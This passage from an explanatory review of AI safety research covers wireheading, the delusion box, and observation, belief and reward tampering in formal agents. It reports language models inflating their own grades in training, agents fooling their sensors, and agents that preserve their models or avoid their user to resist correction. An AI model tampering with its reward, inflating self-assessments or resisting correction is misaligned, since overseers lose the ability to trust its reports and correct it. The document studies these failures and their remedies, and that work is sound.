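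The reinforcement-learning agent needs to overwrite only the reward, so it can still read the rest of each observation and watch for threats. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker generally have to replace the whole observation, so they can no longer see what is happening around them. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeker might first make itself safe, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. It might also choose the box because it decides that achieving its goal without it is too dangerous.

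### How much the arguments prove

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments", and reserve the words "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous work. Their arithmetic is correct, but the results depend heavily on two assumptions.

One assumption is that the agent has already explored enough for P(DB) to be as high as the argument requires. At the start it doesn't know that its actions have two parts, and an ideal Bayesian agent may never find out. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) notes that AIXI, which is such an agent, doesn't always explore enough and can perform badly forever if it starts with a bad prior. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) gives a small example. An agent in a maze starts out nearly sure that the squares next to it are traps, where it would lose 5 points a step forever. It loses only 1 point a step by waiting in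 the corner, so it waits there for the whole run, although the maze contains no traps. An agent with similarly pessimistic beliefs about the box would never learn what the box does.

The other assumption is that a learning knowledge-seeker will come to behave like a fully informed one. Ring and Orseau expect this, but the statement about the knowledge-seeker covers only the fully informed version. That version plans using the true environment, but its utility still depends on the original prior, so it seeks out the history that would teach an ignorant learner the most. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, largely justified the assumption by proving that, for a class of horizon functions, the learner's choices eventually become as good by its own standard as those of an agent that knew the environment from the start. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff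 Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, state that the result covers all deterministic computable environments.

### Knowledge-seekers and noise

The restriction to deterministic environments matters. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that an agent can't fake knowledge by acting on its environment, because it already knows whatever it would put there. But he conceded that his 2011 agent could mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever, and that one could fairly call this self-delusion. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, points to a related condition: the original argument works if the box can't generate random observations. A box that could generate them would give the agent the same kind of noise as the television.

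An observation can be improbable because the agent is unsure which environment it is in, or because the environment itself is random. Ring and Orseau's utility, −ρ(h), and a related version, −log ρ(h), don't distinguish between these two cases. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) replaced these utilities with information gain, which is the entropy of the agent's credences over environments before an observation minus their entropy afterwards. Entropy measures how spread out the credences are, and it falls to zero when the agent is certain.

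Suppose a television shows one of 1,024 equally likely patterns at each step, and a closed door hides one of two equally likely objects. Under the logarithmic utility, every television picture is worth log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, however long the agent watches, while opening the door is worth 1 bit once. An information-gain agent that already knows the television is random gains no information from watching, so it opens the door. The two agents coincide in deterministic environments (Leike, 2016, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*).

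Measured by information gain, a delusion box is worthless to the agent beyond what it learns by trying the box out, whether the output is predictable or random. Orseau and colleagues prove that the agent doesn't treat noise as information, that it learns to predict the effects even of actions it doesn't take, and that it avoids inescapable traps. A prediction-seeking agent might prefer a trap where its actions had no effect, because it could predict every observation there perfectly.

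Aslanides tested the three kinds of knowledge-seeker in AIXIjs, a program that runs approximations of these agents in small mazes. When he put a tile emitting random signals next to the starting point, both of the older agents stopped exploring to watch it, while the information-gain agent explored normally. Even in a maze without a deliberate trap, the information-gain agent had visited 98.8% of the reachable squares after 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs. The agent with Ring and Orseau's utility had visited 86.9%, and the logarithmic one 72.7%. (Part of the last shortfall probably comes from the planning method, which copes badly with a utility that has no upper limit.)

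### Tests of the reward-seeker

AIXIjs also includes a simple version of the delusion box for a reward-seeking agent. The agent searches a maze for a dispenser that gives 100 points at a time. Stepping on one special tile changes the agent's sensors so that every later reward reads as about 10¹⁶, close to the largest whole number the programming language handles safely. The agent can plan only six steps ahead, so it searches for the dispenser as usual until the tile is within six steps, then goes straight to the tile. After that, it has no reason to prefer any action to any other. The agent's behavior closely matches the prediction, but this is a single illustration, and the agent evidently doesn't have to discover what the tile does.

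*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) contains a short theorem and an experiment. (Wireheading means seizing control of one's own reward signal. The name comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains.) The theorem removes the uncertainty about the box by assuming that a tampering action is always available and always yields the maximum reward of 1, while honest work yields at most *r*, which is less than 1. If later rewards shrink by a factor γ per step, the total reward from tampering forever is 1/(1 − γ). The total from doing one step of honest work first is at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). Tampering from the start therefore gains the agent at least 1 − *r*, however patient it is.

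Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks for 500 rounds. In one condition, the model graded its own answers and received those grades as its reward. In another, it also graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure of quality. In the control condition, the model did not grade itself. When Llama's own grades set its reward on a summarising task, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition.

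Some of that gap is ordinary overconfidence. On summaries, the self-grades exceeded the measured quality by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. That leaves roughly 0.37 to attribute to the reward. The inflation also varied between tasks. It was only about 0.20 when the models had to judge whether film reviews were positive, and Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades while still getting 75% of the answers right.

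Unlike Ring and Orseau's agent, which works out that tampering would benefit it and then chooses to tamper, these models learned to tamper by trial and error. The training method tries out answers and makes the well-rewarded ones more likely, so a model can drift towards high grades without understanding why they raise its reward. The experiment confirms that the incentive exists and that this kind of training can find it. It is weaker evidence about how a capable agent that understands its situation would behave. Africa and Ting warn that such a model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether people deploy it.

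### Hibbard's reply: define the goal on a model

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) writes that the delusion box is exactly analogous to the rats only for agents with a reward signal, though he thinks it extends naturally to other agents. His remedy is to compute utility from the agent's inferred model of its environment. He gives two examples of this, and the simpler one amounts to betting on a hidden switch.

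The switch is either on or off. It keeps its position for four steps, then is set again at random, with equal odds. At every step the agent predicts the switch's next position and scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A screen normally shows the switch's position, but the agent can make it show anything.

An agent that watches the screen is sure to win three bets out of four and has an even chance of winning the other, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it keeps control of the screen, it loses track of the switch and wins half the time. The top row of the table gives these figures, and the bottom row gives the scores when the bet has to match the screen instead of the switch, with the other rules unchanged. The agent can then bet on "on", make the screen show "on", and win every time.

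| What the bet must match | Average score if the agent watches | Average score if it controls the screen |
|---|---|---|
| The switch | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| The screen | 0.875 | 1 |

Before it can bet on the switch, the agent has to learn, by experiment, that the switch and the screen are separate. If it controls the screen for a step or two and then stops, the screen usually returns to what it showed before. Something other than the screen must have stored that value, so a good model needs a separate hidden variable. Hibbard therefore gives the agent a training period, in which its only aim is to learn a model, before it starts using its real utility function. In his 2015 book he suggests that the knowledge-seeker's utility could serve as the training goal.

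Conservation of expected evidence suggests why the approach works beyond these examples. Hibbard's utility is linear in the agent's credences about the hidden state. If the agent updates correctly on a fixed model, no choice of observations can raise its average credence that it has won a bet it has already placed. Observations can help it only by improving its later bets, which requires observations of the real environment.

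The agent therefore leaves the screen alone because watching gives it useful information, not because its utility function penalizes delusion itself. In the example, it needs to look only once every four steps, just after chance has set the switch, and it loses nothing by playing with the screen the rest of the time. Hibbard similarly concedes that once the agent has learned an accurate model of a deterministic environment, it can predict everything without looking, and its utility function gives it no reason to prefer real observations to faked ones.

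### Finding the right thing in a changing model

The most serious difficulty is that the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. In Hibbard's scheme, the designer supplies a specification and the agent looks for something in its model that fits. In the switch example, the specification is "the environment variable that is observed". For an agent meant to look after John Smith, it might consist of a name, an address and some photographs, and the agent would also have to recognise what counts as good health. The specification may fit nothing in the model, or several things. If nothing fits, the agent may fail, or keep learning in case it finds a match. Hibbard accepts that his approach won't work in arbitrary environments, but expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work there.

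He also replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself trying to dry his hair. This is a fair answer to the worry about honest mistakes, since nearly any goal is dangerous in an agent that misunderstands its surroundings. It is weaker if the agent can influence which model it adopts, because the agent could then benefit from a mistake.

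Hibbard proves that an agent which judges every change by its present utility function will not choose to replace that function. His proof assumes that the environment can't read or write the agent's program and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. But an agent can keep the same specification and still apply it to something else, and Hibbard acknowledges that what the specification matches may change as the model changes. If an agent's model had no separate variable for the switch, the specification "the environment variable that is observed" might match the screen, and controlling the screen would again be worth 1 at every step.

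## Observation tampering and belief tampering in causal influence diagrams

The agent in Hibbard's example might therefore seem to have a reason to adopt a model that merges the switch with the screen. One way to check is to draw its situation as a causal influence diagram, a graph of an agent's decisions, the chance events around it and its utilities. The graph's shape alone can sometimes show that the agent could gain nothing by influencing some part of its surroundings or its own memory.

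### How to read the diagrams

Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for utilities, and circles for everything else (the chance nodes). A solid arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node it comes from may directly affect it. A dotted arrow into a decision is an information link, which means that the agent knows the value of the node it comes from when making that decision. The arrows never form a loop. A full model also specifies the probability of each value of every chance and utility node, given the values of the nodes with arrows into it. The agent chooses a policy that maximizes the expected sum of the utilities, and each decision can depend only on what its information links provide.

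Suppose the manager who weighs the harm decides whether to rig the sampling line, reads the laboratory report, and then decides whether to release the batch. Solid arrows run from the rigging decision and the contamination to the report. Dotted arrows run from the report and the rigging decision to the release decision, since she remembers whether she rigged the line. Solid arrows run from the release decision and the contamination to her utility.

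The first of two rules for reading such a graph is the path rule. Influencing a node can be a means to utility only if the node lies on a directed path (one that follows the arrows) from a decision to a utility. The contamination lies on no such path, because no arrow leads to it from any of the manager's decisions. She would benefit from cleaner goods, but nothing she can do in this graph would make them cleaner.

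*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes value of control from an instrumental control incentive. A node has value of control if the agent would do better by setting it, whether or not the agent can influence it. An instrumental control incentive also requires that the agent can. It exists if, under every optimal policy, a different decision could change expected utility when its effect passes only through that node and everything else proceeds as before. The paper proves that the path rule is exact for problems with a single decision, meaning that the incentive arises for some choice of parameters if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through the node to the utility.

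Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. One path in the diagram runs from the posts to the user's opinions to the clicks, so the system may gain by changing those opinions. The path disappears if the designers instead reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user. But that model must predict what the user would have clicked on originally. If its predictions reflect the effects of earlier posts, the problem returns.

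The information rule covers nodes that can affect a utility only through the agent's own later actions. The agent can gain from influencing such a node only by making it more informative about something else. The manager's laboratory report is such a node because it affects her utility only through her decision whether to release the batch. At a starting credence of 0.4, the better of the two tests was worth 0.32 to her. If she rigs the line, she remembers doing so, so her credence stays at 0.4, she holds the batch and she gets 0. A perfect test would be worth 0.6, so she could gain up to 0.28 by improving the laboratory and nothing by corrupting it.

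This is Good's theorem in graphical form, and it relies on the same premise, that the agent can ignore what it learns. A prohibition that depends on credence breaks this premise, so the information rule fails. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) states the result formally and proves it for a single decision. In the paper's example, a system recommends how many calories a person should eat, using the step count from a fitness tracker. Better tracker firmware would help the system, because the step count would then be a better measure of the person's physical activity. A better estimate of walking distance would not help if it came from the step count alone. The manager makes two decisions, so the theorem doesn't cover her case, but the arithmetic above shows that the result holds there too.

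### Ruling out an incentive without proving one

A missing path shows that one thing can't affect another. A path shows only that it might. To see the difference, suppose the manager's employer adds a bonus of *b* for every clean report. There is now an arrow straight from the report to her utility, and neither rule excludes rigging. If she leaves the line alone, she expects 0.52*b* + 0.32, because the report comes back clean 52% of the time. If she rigs it, she gets *b* for certain and holds the batch. Rigging pays only if

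b > 0.32/0.48,

which is two thirds. The graph is the same for a bonus of 0.1, where she leaves the line alone, and a bonus of 1, where she rigs it. It would even be the same for a bonus of zero, since an arrow only permits an effect.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues accept this limit. Their criteria can't compare the strength of two incentives, and diagrams are also poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time. More seriously, someone has to know the causal structure to draw the diagram. Every missing arrow is an assumption that one variable doesn't directly affect another, and a capable agent may find a causal path that the designer left out. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues mention that in the game Super Mario, the right sequence of moves makes the game run arbitrary code, which could in principle be used to rewrite the score.

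### Fake diamonds on the camera

Everitt and colleagues apply the two rules to observation tampering in a small grid. The agent is supposed to push a diamond into a goal area, but it can see only four nearby squares. Its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Stepping on one special square adds a fake diamond to its view, and stepping on another adds fake rocks. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to its camera lens. If it tries to add a fifth, they all vanish.

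The agent collects the most reward by stepping on the first special square until all four squares in its view show diamonds, and then going to look at the goal area. The diagram has a separate node for how observations depend on the world, and a path runs from the action through that node and the observation to the reward. The path rule therefore allows for an incentive to tamper, and with the rewards in this grid, the agent has one.

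Like the manager, the agent loses something by tampering with its view, because it also needs that view to navigate. It would lose nothing if the reward came from a separate camera, which it could cover with fakes while keeping its own view clear. Similarly, if the manager's bonus depended on a second report that she never used, any positive bonus would be enough to make her rig it.

The 2019 version of the paper explains why it is hard to fix this problem by having the agent judge future states according to how its camera works now, before any tampering. A designer can give the agent a copy of its reward function, because that is usually a program on a nearby computer. But the relation between the world and a camera image is very complex, and no designer has it written down.

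### Rewards computed from histories and beliefs

A designer can instead base the reward on the full history of actions and observations. If some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, the reward function can reward the agent for as long as the history matches that policy, and stop at the first departure. In the grid, it would reward the agent only if it took one step up, moved to the right and then stopped. This proves that a reward on histories can prevent observation tampering, but the method has no practical use, because anyone who knew the right policy could program it directly.

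The reward can also depend on beliefs, as Hibbard proposed. A belief state is a convenient summary of a long history, but Everitt and colleagues leave to future experiments the question of which kind of reward is easier to design. In the grid, the agent's view is accurate at the start, and the agent can always clear it again. Keeping track of the real diamond behind the fakes therefore helps a model predict future views, since the real one will reappear when the fakes vanish. The reward can then depend on the agent's belief about the real diamond and ignore the pictures.

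This works only if the history sometimes reveals whether the agent has done the task. If no possible observation distinguished a real diamond from a fake, training a model on observations would not lead it to represent the difference. Giving reward only when the belief state makes success clear can encourage the agent to find out whether it has succeeded.

The reward function must also decode the belief state correctly, which may be hard when that state is a long list of numbers inside a neural network. If it wrongly counts some belief states as success, the agent can earn reward by entering them, without tampering with anything. Africa and Ting point out that this problem calls for a better-specified reward, whereas tampering calls for a design in which the agent can't control its reward signal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal influence diagrams to study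 the closely related problem of getting a system to reveal what it knows.

Planning with belief states does not by itself prevent tampering. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers an agent that plans over its belief states but can rewire the source of its reward, and assumes that the rewired reward exceeds every genuine one. Rewiring is then the best action in every belief state. The agent may know that it has achieved nothing, because its goal is the reward signal and it uses its beliefs only to predict that signal. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) notes that in most research of this kind, exploiting the reward channel is the best policy and the open question is whether agents find it. The learners in that paper can also tamper, but their internal reward is capped, which limits how much tampering can add.

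### Present beliefs about the future, and future beliefs

If reward depends on belief, the agent might edit the belief directly instead of tampering with its observations. In the 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues compare this to Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would let a person believe that the world was perfect. They argue that none of the agents in the paper would want to use one. Even if such an agent can change its later beliefs, it chooses each action by what it believes at the time.

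Suppose the robot in the grid can either push the diamond, which succeeds with probability 0.9, or step into a machine that rewrites its memory so that it becomes certain the diamond is in the goal area. It gets 1 if the diamond is there at the end. The agents of 2019 give a plan the value

V(plan) = E[Σₖ R(state at time k)],

where the expectation uses their present beliefs. Pushing is worth 0.9. The machine is worth 0, because the robot can predict that the diamond won't have moved. It can also predict that it will be delighted, but its delight doesn't appear in the formula.

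It takes only a small change to produce an agent that would use the machine:

V(plan) = E[Σₖ R(belief held at time k)].

If the robot pushes the diamond and then looks, its credence will be 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so pushing is still worth 0.9. The machine is now worth 1.

The two designs are hard to tell apart in ordinary use. If the robot updates honestly and its reward is linear in its credences, conservation of expected evidence makes the two formulas give every plan the same value. The formulas give different values only when the robot gets a chance to form beliefs in some other way, so a designer who had tested it without such a machine would have no evidence about which design it had.

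The 2019 formula requires a reward on states, so it can't be used when the reward depends on the robot's belief, such as a reward for being sure of its position. The designer can still choose to base that reward on either the belief the robot will actually hold or the belief its present model would form from the full record of what the robot did and saw. The final version of the paper, from 2021, defines belief-based rewards in the second way. The table applies all three designs to the diamond.

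| What the plan's value depends on | Pushing the diamond | Rewriting memory |
|---|---|---|
| Future states, by present beliefs | 0.9 | 0 |
| The belief that the present model would form from the full record | 0.9 | 0 |
| The belief that the agent will actually hold | 0.9 | 1 |

The 2019 version supports its argument with a diagram in which the agent's memory has its own node. The agent can tamper with that node at the first step and uses it to choose an action at the second. The only path from the memory to a later reward runs through that second action. By the information rule, the agent can therefore gain from tampering only by making its memory more informative, so it has no reason to forget an awkward fact.

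Everitt and colleagues say that the diagram captures many kinds of belief tampering but not all. The diagram represents what the agent believes about its situation, so a complete treatment would need a diagram that contains a copy of itself. They also restrict the argument to agents that plan with a model, and allow that the question may be subtler for agents that learn which actions bring reward without predicting their consequences. This restriction is serious because such a learner makes no forecast that could deter it from tampering. If it ever stumbled on the memory machine, and its later reward depended on its later belief, the reward would reinforce whatever actions had led it there.

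### Why an agent may want to preserve its model

The final version drops the separate discussion of belief tampering and replaces the general denial with two narrower claims. Both concern how beliefs are encoded. If further training changes the numbers a model uses to represent a belief, but the reward function still uses the old encoding, the agent may start working against its earlier goal.

Whether the agent would try to prevent this depends on how it plans. Everitt and colleagues call an agent TI-considering (TI stands for time inconsistency) if it takes into account that its later choices may follow a different model. Such an agent can foresee that its later self will work against its present goal, so it may want to preserve its predictive model. In the diagram, this incentive follows the path from its present action to the later model, then to the later action, and then to the reward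 as the present agent counts it.

This path also goes through a later action, but the information rule doesn't apply because that action serves a different goal. In the diagram, the later self is a separate agent. An agent whose goal stays the same wants its later self to be well informed, but one that expects its goal to change may prefer to keep its later self as it is now. It could also protect its goal by having the reward function updated along with the model.

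An agent that wants to preserve its model wants nearly the opposite of a comforting delusion, but it may still resist being corrected, because honest retraining changes the model just as tampering does.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as though it would make every later choice with its present model. If it also assumes that its later selves will not treat their own models as evidence about the world, no path runs from its action through a later model to its reward, so it has no reason to influence the model. This holds only if the reward function stays fixed and the model is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The model would not be private if an overseer inspected it and acted on what he found.

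Because of this indifference, a TI-ignoring agent won't protect its model from an accident, and after a bad update it will pursue whatever the reward function rewards under its new beliefs. It may also damage the model as a side effect of other actions, since the rules cover only what an agent would do as a means to reward.

The two versions are consistent in that neither gives the agent a reason to make itself believe that things are better than they are. But the 2019 argument covered only memory, and it assumed that the reward would attach to the right things in the agent's model, such as real diamonds, at every step. If the reward is instead computed from an encoding that can change, the agent may care about its later beliefs, depending on how its planner is designed.

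Designers can also remove paths by shortening the agent's horizon. *MONA* (2025) trains agents to optimise only the immediate step and relies on an overseer's approval for foresight. Under the path rule, an ordinary agent may have an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent may have an incentive to control only the next state and the rewards for its current action. The MONA agent also doesn't take into account a memory that matters only at later steps.

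### Planners that exploit their own world model

Many systems consist of a learned model of the world and a policy optimiser, which searches for behaviour that scores well in the model. Engineers often find that the optimiser has chosen behaviour that scores well only because the model is wrong, which looks like a counterexample to the preceding argument. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner controlled a robot arm that had to move a cube. One of its models predicted that the cube would stick to the arm even when the grasp missed. Better search can't fix this, because the error is in the model. The researchers let the planner act, recorded its failures and retrained the model and the planner on them. On the harder tasks, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with that model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another.

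According to the 2019 version, whether such a system has gained by having false beliefs depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent is the whole system, its goal is to move the cube, and it has gained nothing, because it expected to be holding a cube and isn't. If the agent is the optimiser alone, the model is part of its environment and the predicted score is its utility. The model's predictions then lie on a path from the optimiser's decision to its utility, and it may well benefit from their errors.

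Even then, the optimiser has picked plans that the model gets wrong without changing the model, so this isn't belief tampering in the sense used here. Everitt and colleagues also consider it a milder problem than reward tampering, because it usually leaves the system ineffective, whereas an agent that has tampered with its reward may still capably pursue the wrong goal.

An error in the model can also mislead a system that isn't searching for errors. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) reports a case in which one language model played a text game that another was simulating. When the player tried dancing in a closet, the simulator returned a message that dancing was impossible there but added ten points anyway. The player treated the points as evidence, as it would have treated real ones, so it concluded that amusing actions score and tried singing next.

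*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies when a model is safe to optimise against. It calls a model exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one scores higher in the model and the other scores higher in the real world. Suppose the available policies include every slight variation on at least one policy that gives every action some probability. Then every imperfect model is exploitable unless the policies' scores put them in exactly the same order in the model as in the real world, or all the policies score equally in one of the two. Restricting the choice to nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent exploitability.

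This sounds worse than it is. The theorem shows that a misranked pair exists, but the two policies may be almost equally good, and the optimiser may never choose between them. The paper therefore also works out how far ahead an agent can plan before large misrankings become possible. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the model's largest error in the probability of any set of next states. Say that a misranking is larger than ε if the model prefers one policy by more than ε while reality prefers the other by more than ε. The theorem rules out such misrankings as long as the effective horizon, which is 1/(1 − γ) for a discount factor γ, is no longer than

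H = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps for an error of 0.01 and 101 steps for an error of 0.0001. The agent therefore needs a model a hundred times more accurate to plan about ten times further ahead.

*Dream-MPC* (2026) is consistent with this. Its planner looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step. On a task of swinging up a two-jointed pendulum, its predicted returns stayed close to the actual ones over three training runs with ten test episodes each. This is only one task, though. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the state of the world, so it doesn't yet cover agents that plan over belief states.

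### Memories that the environment can alter

An agent that judges its plans by its present beliefs still depends on those beliefs being sound. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) studies agents whose memory is stored by the environment, which can rewrite it. Like the agents with the delusion box, they are variants of AIXI. At every step, the agent receives an entire history, real or fake, and acts as though it were true.

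The agent can tell that the record has been altered if it contains an action that the agent's own policy would never have chosen at that point. But an environment can easily evade this check by repeatedly letting the record grow for some number of steps, deleting the latter half of the new entries, and changing the last remaining observation. Every action in the record is still the one the agent would have taken given the entries before it, so the agent doesn't detect the alterations, and their number grows for as long as the process continues.

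A reliable watch would expose this trick, because the record would be too short. The environment then has to replace the record with a fabricated one of the right length, for which it must predict what the agent would have done. Orseau and Ring argue that the reward-seeking and prediction-seeking agents eventually settle into predictable behaviour in some environments, which can then deceive them any number of times. The knowledge-seeking agent can be deceived only finitely often. If its actions were always predictable, two environments could differ only in how they respond to actions that it never takes. It would never discover the difference, which contradicts the proof that it eventually learns its environment. (They offer this as an argument and not as a theorem, and admit that some simple transformation of a true record might still get through.)

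When an environment can alter an agent's memory, acting at random can be an advantage. For example, an environment with two possible actions might record the action the agent takes at its second step, and from then on give a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the other action. As long as the agent repeats the recorded action, the environment keeps giving it the same memory. A deterministic agent always acts the same way given the same memory, so it never gets a reward. An agent that chooses by coin toss gets an average reward of one half per step.

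The discussion so far concerns what an environment can do to an agent, and the argument about present beliefs concerned what an agent would do to itself. Both questions arise in Orseau and Ring's design for an agent that knows its memory may change. They define its utility as a function of the latest observation, which in their framework is the agent's next memory. An arrow therefore runs directly from memory to utility, without passing through any later action, and the information rule no longer applies. If this agent can influence what it will remember, it benefits from giving itself a memory that scores well, whether or not that memory is true.

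Another difficulty with the design is that an agent that can't trust its memory doesn't know what it did before, or even how many steps have passed. To choose an action, it must consider how it might have arrived at its present memory, which depends on what it would have chosen earlier under the same uncertainty. Orseau and Ring stop the regress by giving equal weight to all action sequences of the same length, but they suspect that there may be no single correct way to assign these probabilities. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove that a variant of AIXI has several of the failures commonly attributed to AIXI when it is part of the world it acts in.

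Many current language-model agents have a simpler kind of alterable memory, notes that they write to themselves and read in later sessions. *The Memory Trap* (2026) compared how such agents behave with and without memories of harmless conversations, and found that the memories often led to unsafe or unreliable behaviour in situations where they no longer applied. Sometimes the agent had written a note that was broader than what the user had said, and sometimes it over-generalised from an accurate transcript. Nobody had attacked these agents, and the explanation does not depend on their gaining from the mistakes, so a design that removed every incentive for belief tampering would not have prevented these mistakes.

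## Agents that could steer what they learn to value

Hibbard's remedy requires the designer to write the utility function in advance, which is hard for a task like making people happy. A designer can instead have the agent learn from evidence what to value. But an agent that is unsure which utility function is right may gain by arranging evidence in favor of one that is easy to satisfy.

### True and observed reward

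Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that treats its reward as evidence about the right utility function. The agent takes a single action, which leads to a state *s*. A judge who knows the right utility function looks at that state and issues a true reward ř, equal to the state's utility. The agent sees only an observed reward,

r = d(ř).

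Here *d* is the self-delusion function, which describes the condition of the agent's sensors in state *s*. If the sensors are accurate, *d* leaves the reward unchanged. If the agent has rigged them to report a win, *d* turns every true reward into 1, much as the delusion box did for the reward-seeking agent.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. *B* is about what will happen: B(s | a) is the agent's credence that action *a* leads to state *s*, and B(r | s) is its credence that it will then observe reward *r*. *C* is about what is valuable: C(u) is its credence that *u* is the right utility function, and C(r | s) is its total credence in the functions that give state *s* the value *r*. The agent uses *B* to predict what its sensors will read and *C* to predict what the judge will award. Everitt and Hutter assume that B(r | s) and C(r | s) are equal wherever the sensors are accurate. They can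 differ if the agent tampers with its sensors. An agent that fixes its sensors at 1 is sure to observe 1, but it may still doubt that the judge would award 1.

When a reward arrives, the agent takes it at face value. It rules out every utility function that would have given the state a different value. The value of an action is the expected utility under these updated credences, summed over all states, rewards and utility functions:

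V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s).

Without further restrictions, this agent behaves exactly like one that maximises reward. Observing *r* rules out every utility function except those with u(s) = r, so the agent values the state at *r* whichever of them is right. The formula therefore reduces to the expected observed reward.

### Losing at chess on purpose

In Everitt and Hutter's example, a chess-playing agent can bring about either a neutral position or a loss, and can set its sensor however it likes. It knows that a neutral position is worth 0. It assigns a credence of 2/3 to the correct hypothesis, that losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth 1.

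If the agent loses without tampering with its sensor, its expected utility is −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3. If it loses and sets its sensor to always read 1, that reading rules out the utility function on which losing is bad. The agent is then sure that losing was the right goal, so the action is worth 1 to it.

To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter allow only consistency-preserving actions. An action is consistency preserving if *B* and *C* give the same probability to every reward in every state to which it might lead:

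B(r | s) = C(r | s).

| Action | Value without the restriction | Chance of observing 1, by *B* | Chance of a true reward of 1, by *C* | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral position, honest sensor | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Lose, honest sensor | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | yes |
| Lose, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | no |
| Lose, sensor swaps 1 and −1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | no |

The best allowed action is the neutral position. (Everitt and Hutter also list the swap, and a sensor fixed at 0, as consistency preserving. By their definition this holds in the neutral position, where the honest reward is 0 anyway, but not after a loss.)

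The general proof takes two steps. For any allowed action, the agent's average later credence in a utility function *u* is

Σᵣ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = Σᵣ C(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = C(u).

The condition permits the replacement of *B* by *C*, and the rest is conservation of expected evidence. Everitt and Hutter call the result expected ethics preservation, and adapt it from a principle that Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2015. Substituting it into the value formula gives

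V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s).

The observed reward has dropped out of the agent's calculation, so the agent can no longer gain by tampering with it, but it can still learn from what it observes. Deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't make you more confident that there is milk, but seeing milk should. Self-delusion is like deciding to look while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

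A designer could skip the condition and build an agent directly on the last formula. Over many steps, however, that agent's goal would change whenever *C* changed, so it might try to protect its present goal by not learning. Everitt and colleagues describe this in a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid where the initial reward function wrongly favours rocks, and the agent gets a correction if it walks past its user. An agent that foresees its change of goal avoids the user and gathers rocks. The consistency-preserving agent has no such reason to resist correction, because its value formula already uses the credences it will have after learning.

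Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a simulation with 20 states, combining five states of the world with four sensor settings (honest, sign-reversed, fixed at −3 and fixed at 3). Rewards ran from −3 to 3, and there were ten candidate utility functions. The reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor fixed at 3. The consistency-preserving agent first recovered *C* from *B*'s predictions in two states known to be honest. Under most parameter settings, the condition then allowed it to choose only states with honest sensors. The simulation confirms the arithmetic in a world where the agent can go straight to any state, but gives little evidence of how hard it would be to match *B* and *C* in a realistic world. Everitt and Hutter do not settle how well the result holds if the two match only approximately.

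The theorem also doesn't rule out all delusion. An agent may tamper with its sensors where it gains nothing by doing so, or someone else may tamper with them. A harder case is a candidate utility function that values a state at whatever the sensors report. No reward can be evidence against this function. If the agent became certain of it, *C* would predict the reading of a sensor fixed at one value as well as *B* does, and the condition would allow the agent to fix the sensor at that value.

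### A limit built from the agent's own beliefs

Like the manager's rule, the consistency condition is a prohibition that depends on belief, but here it is the remedy. The agent would still value losing with a fixed sensor at 1, and only the condition prevents it. The proof doesn't address whether the agent could get around the condition by first changing *B* or *C*, because the agent acts only once and has both sets of beliefs before it does.

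Suppose the agent could make an earlier move that erases its knowledge that the sensor will be stuck at 1. *B* would then predict an honest reading, and the condition would allow the agent to lose. But the agent also uses *B* to value the action, which would now be worth −1/3, so it would no longer want to lose. The manager under the rule lacks this protection, because if she lowers her credence in contamination, the ban lifts and release is still worth 1 to her.

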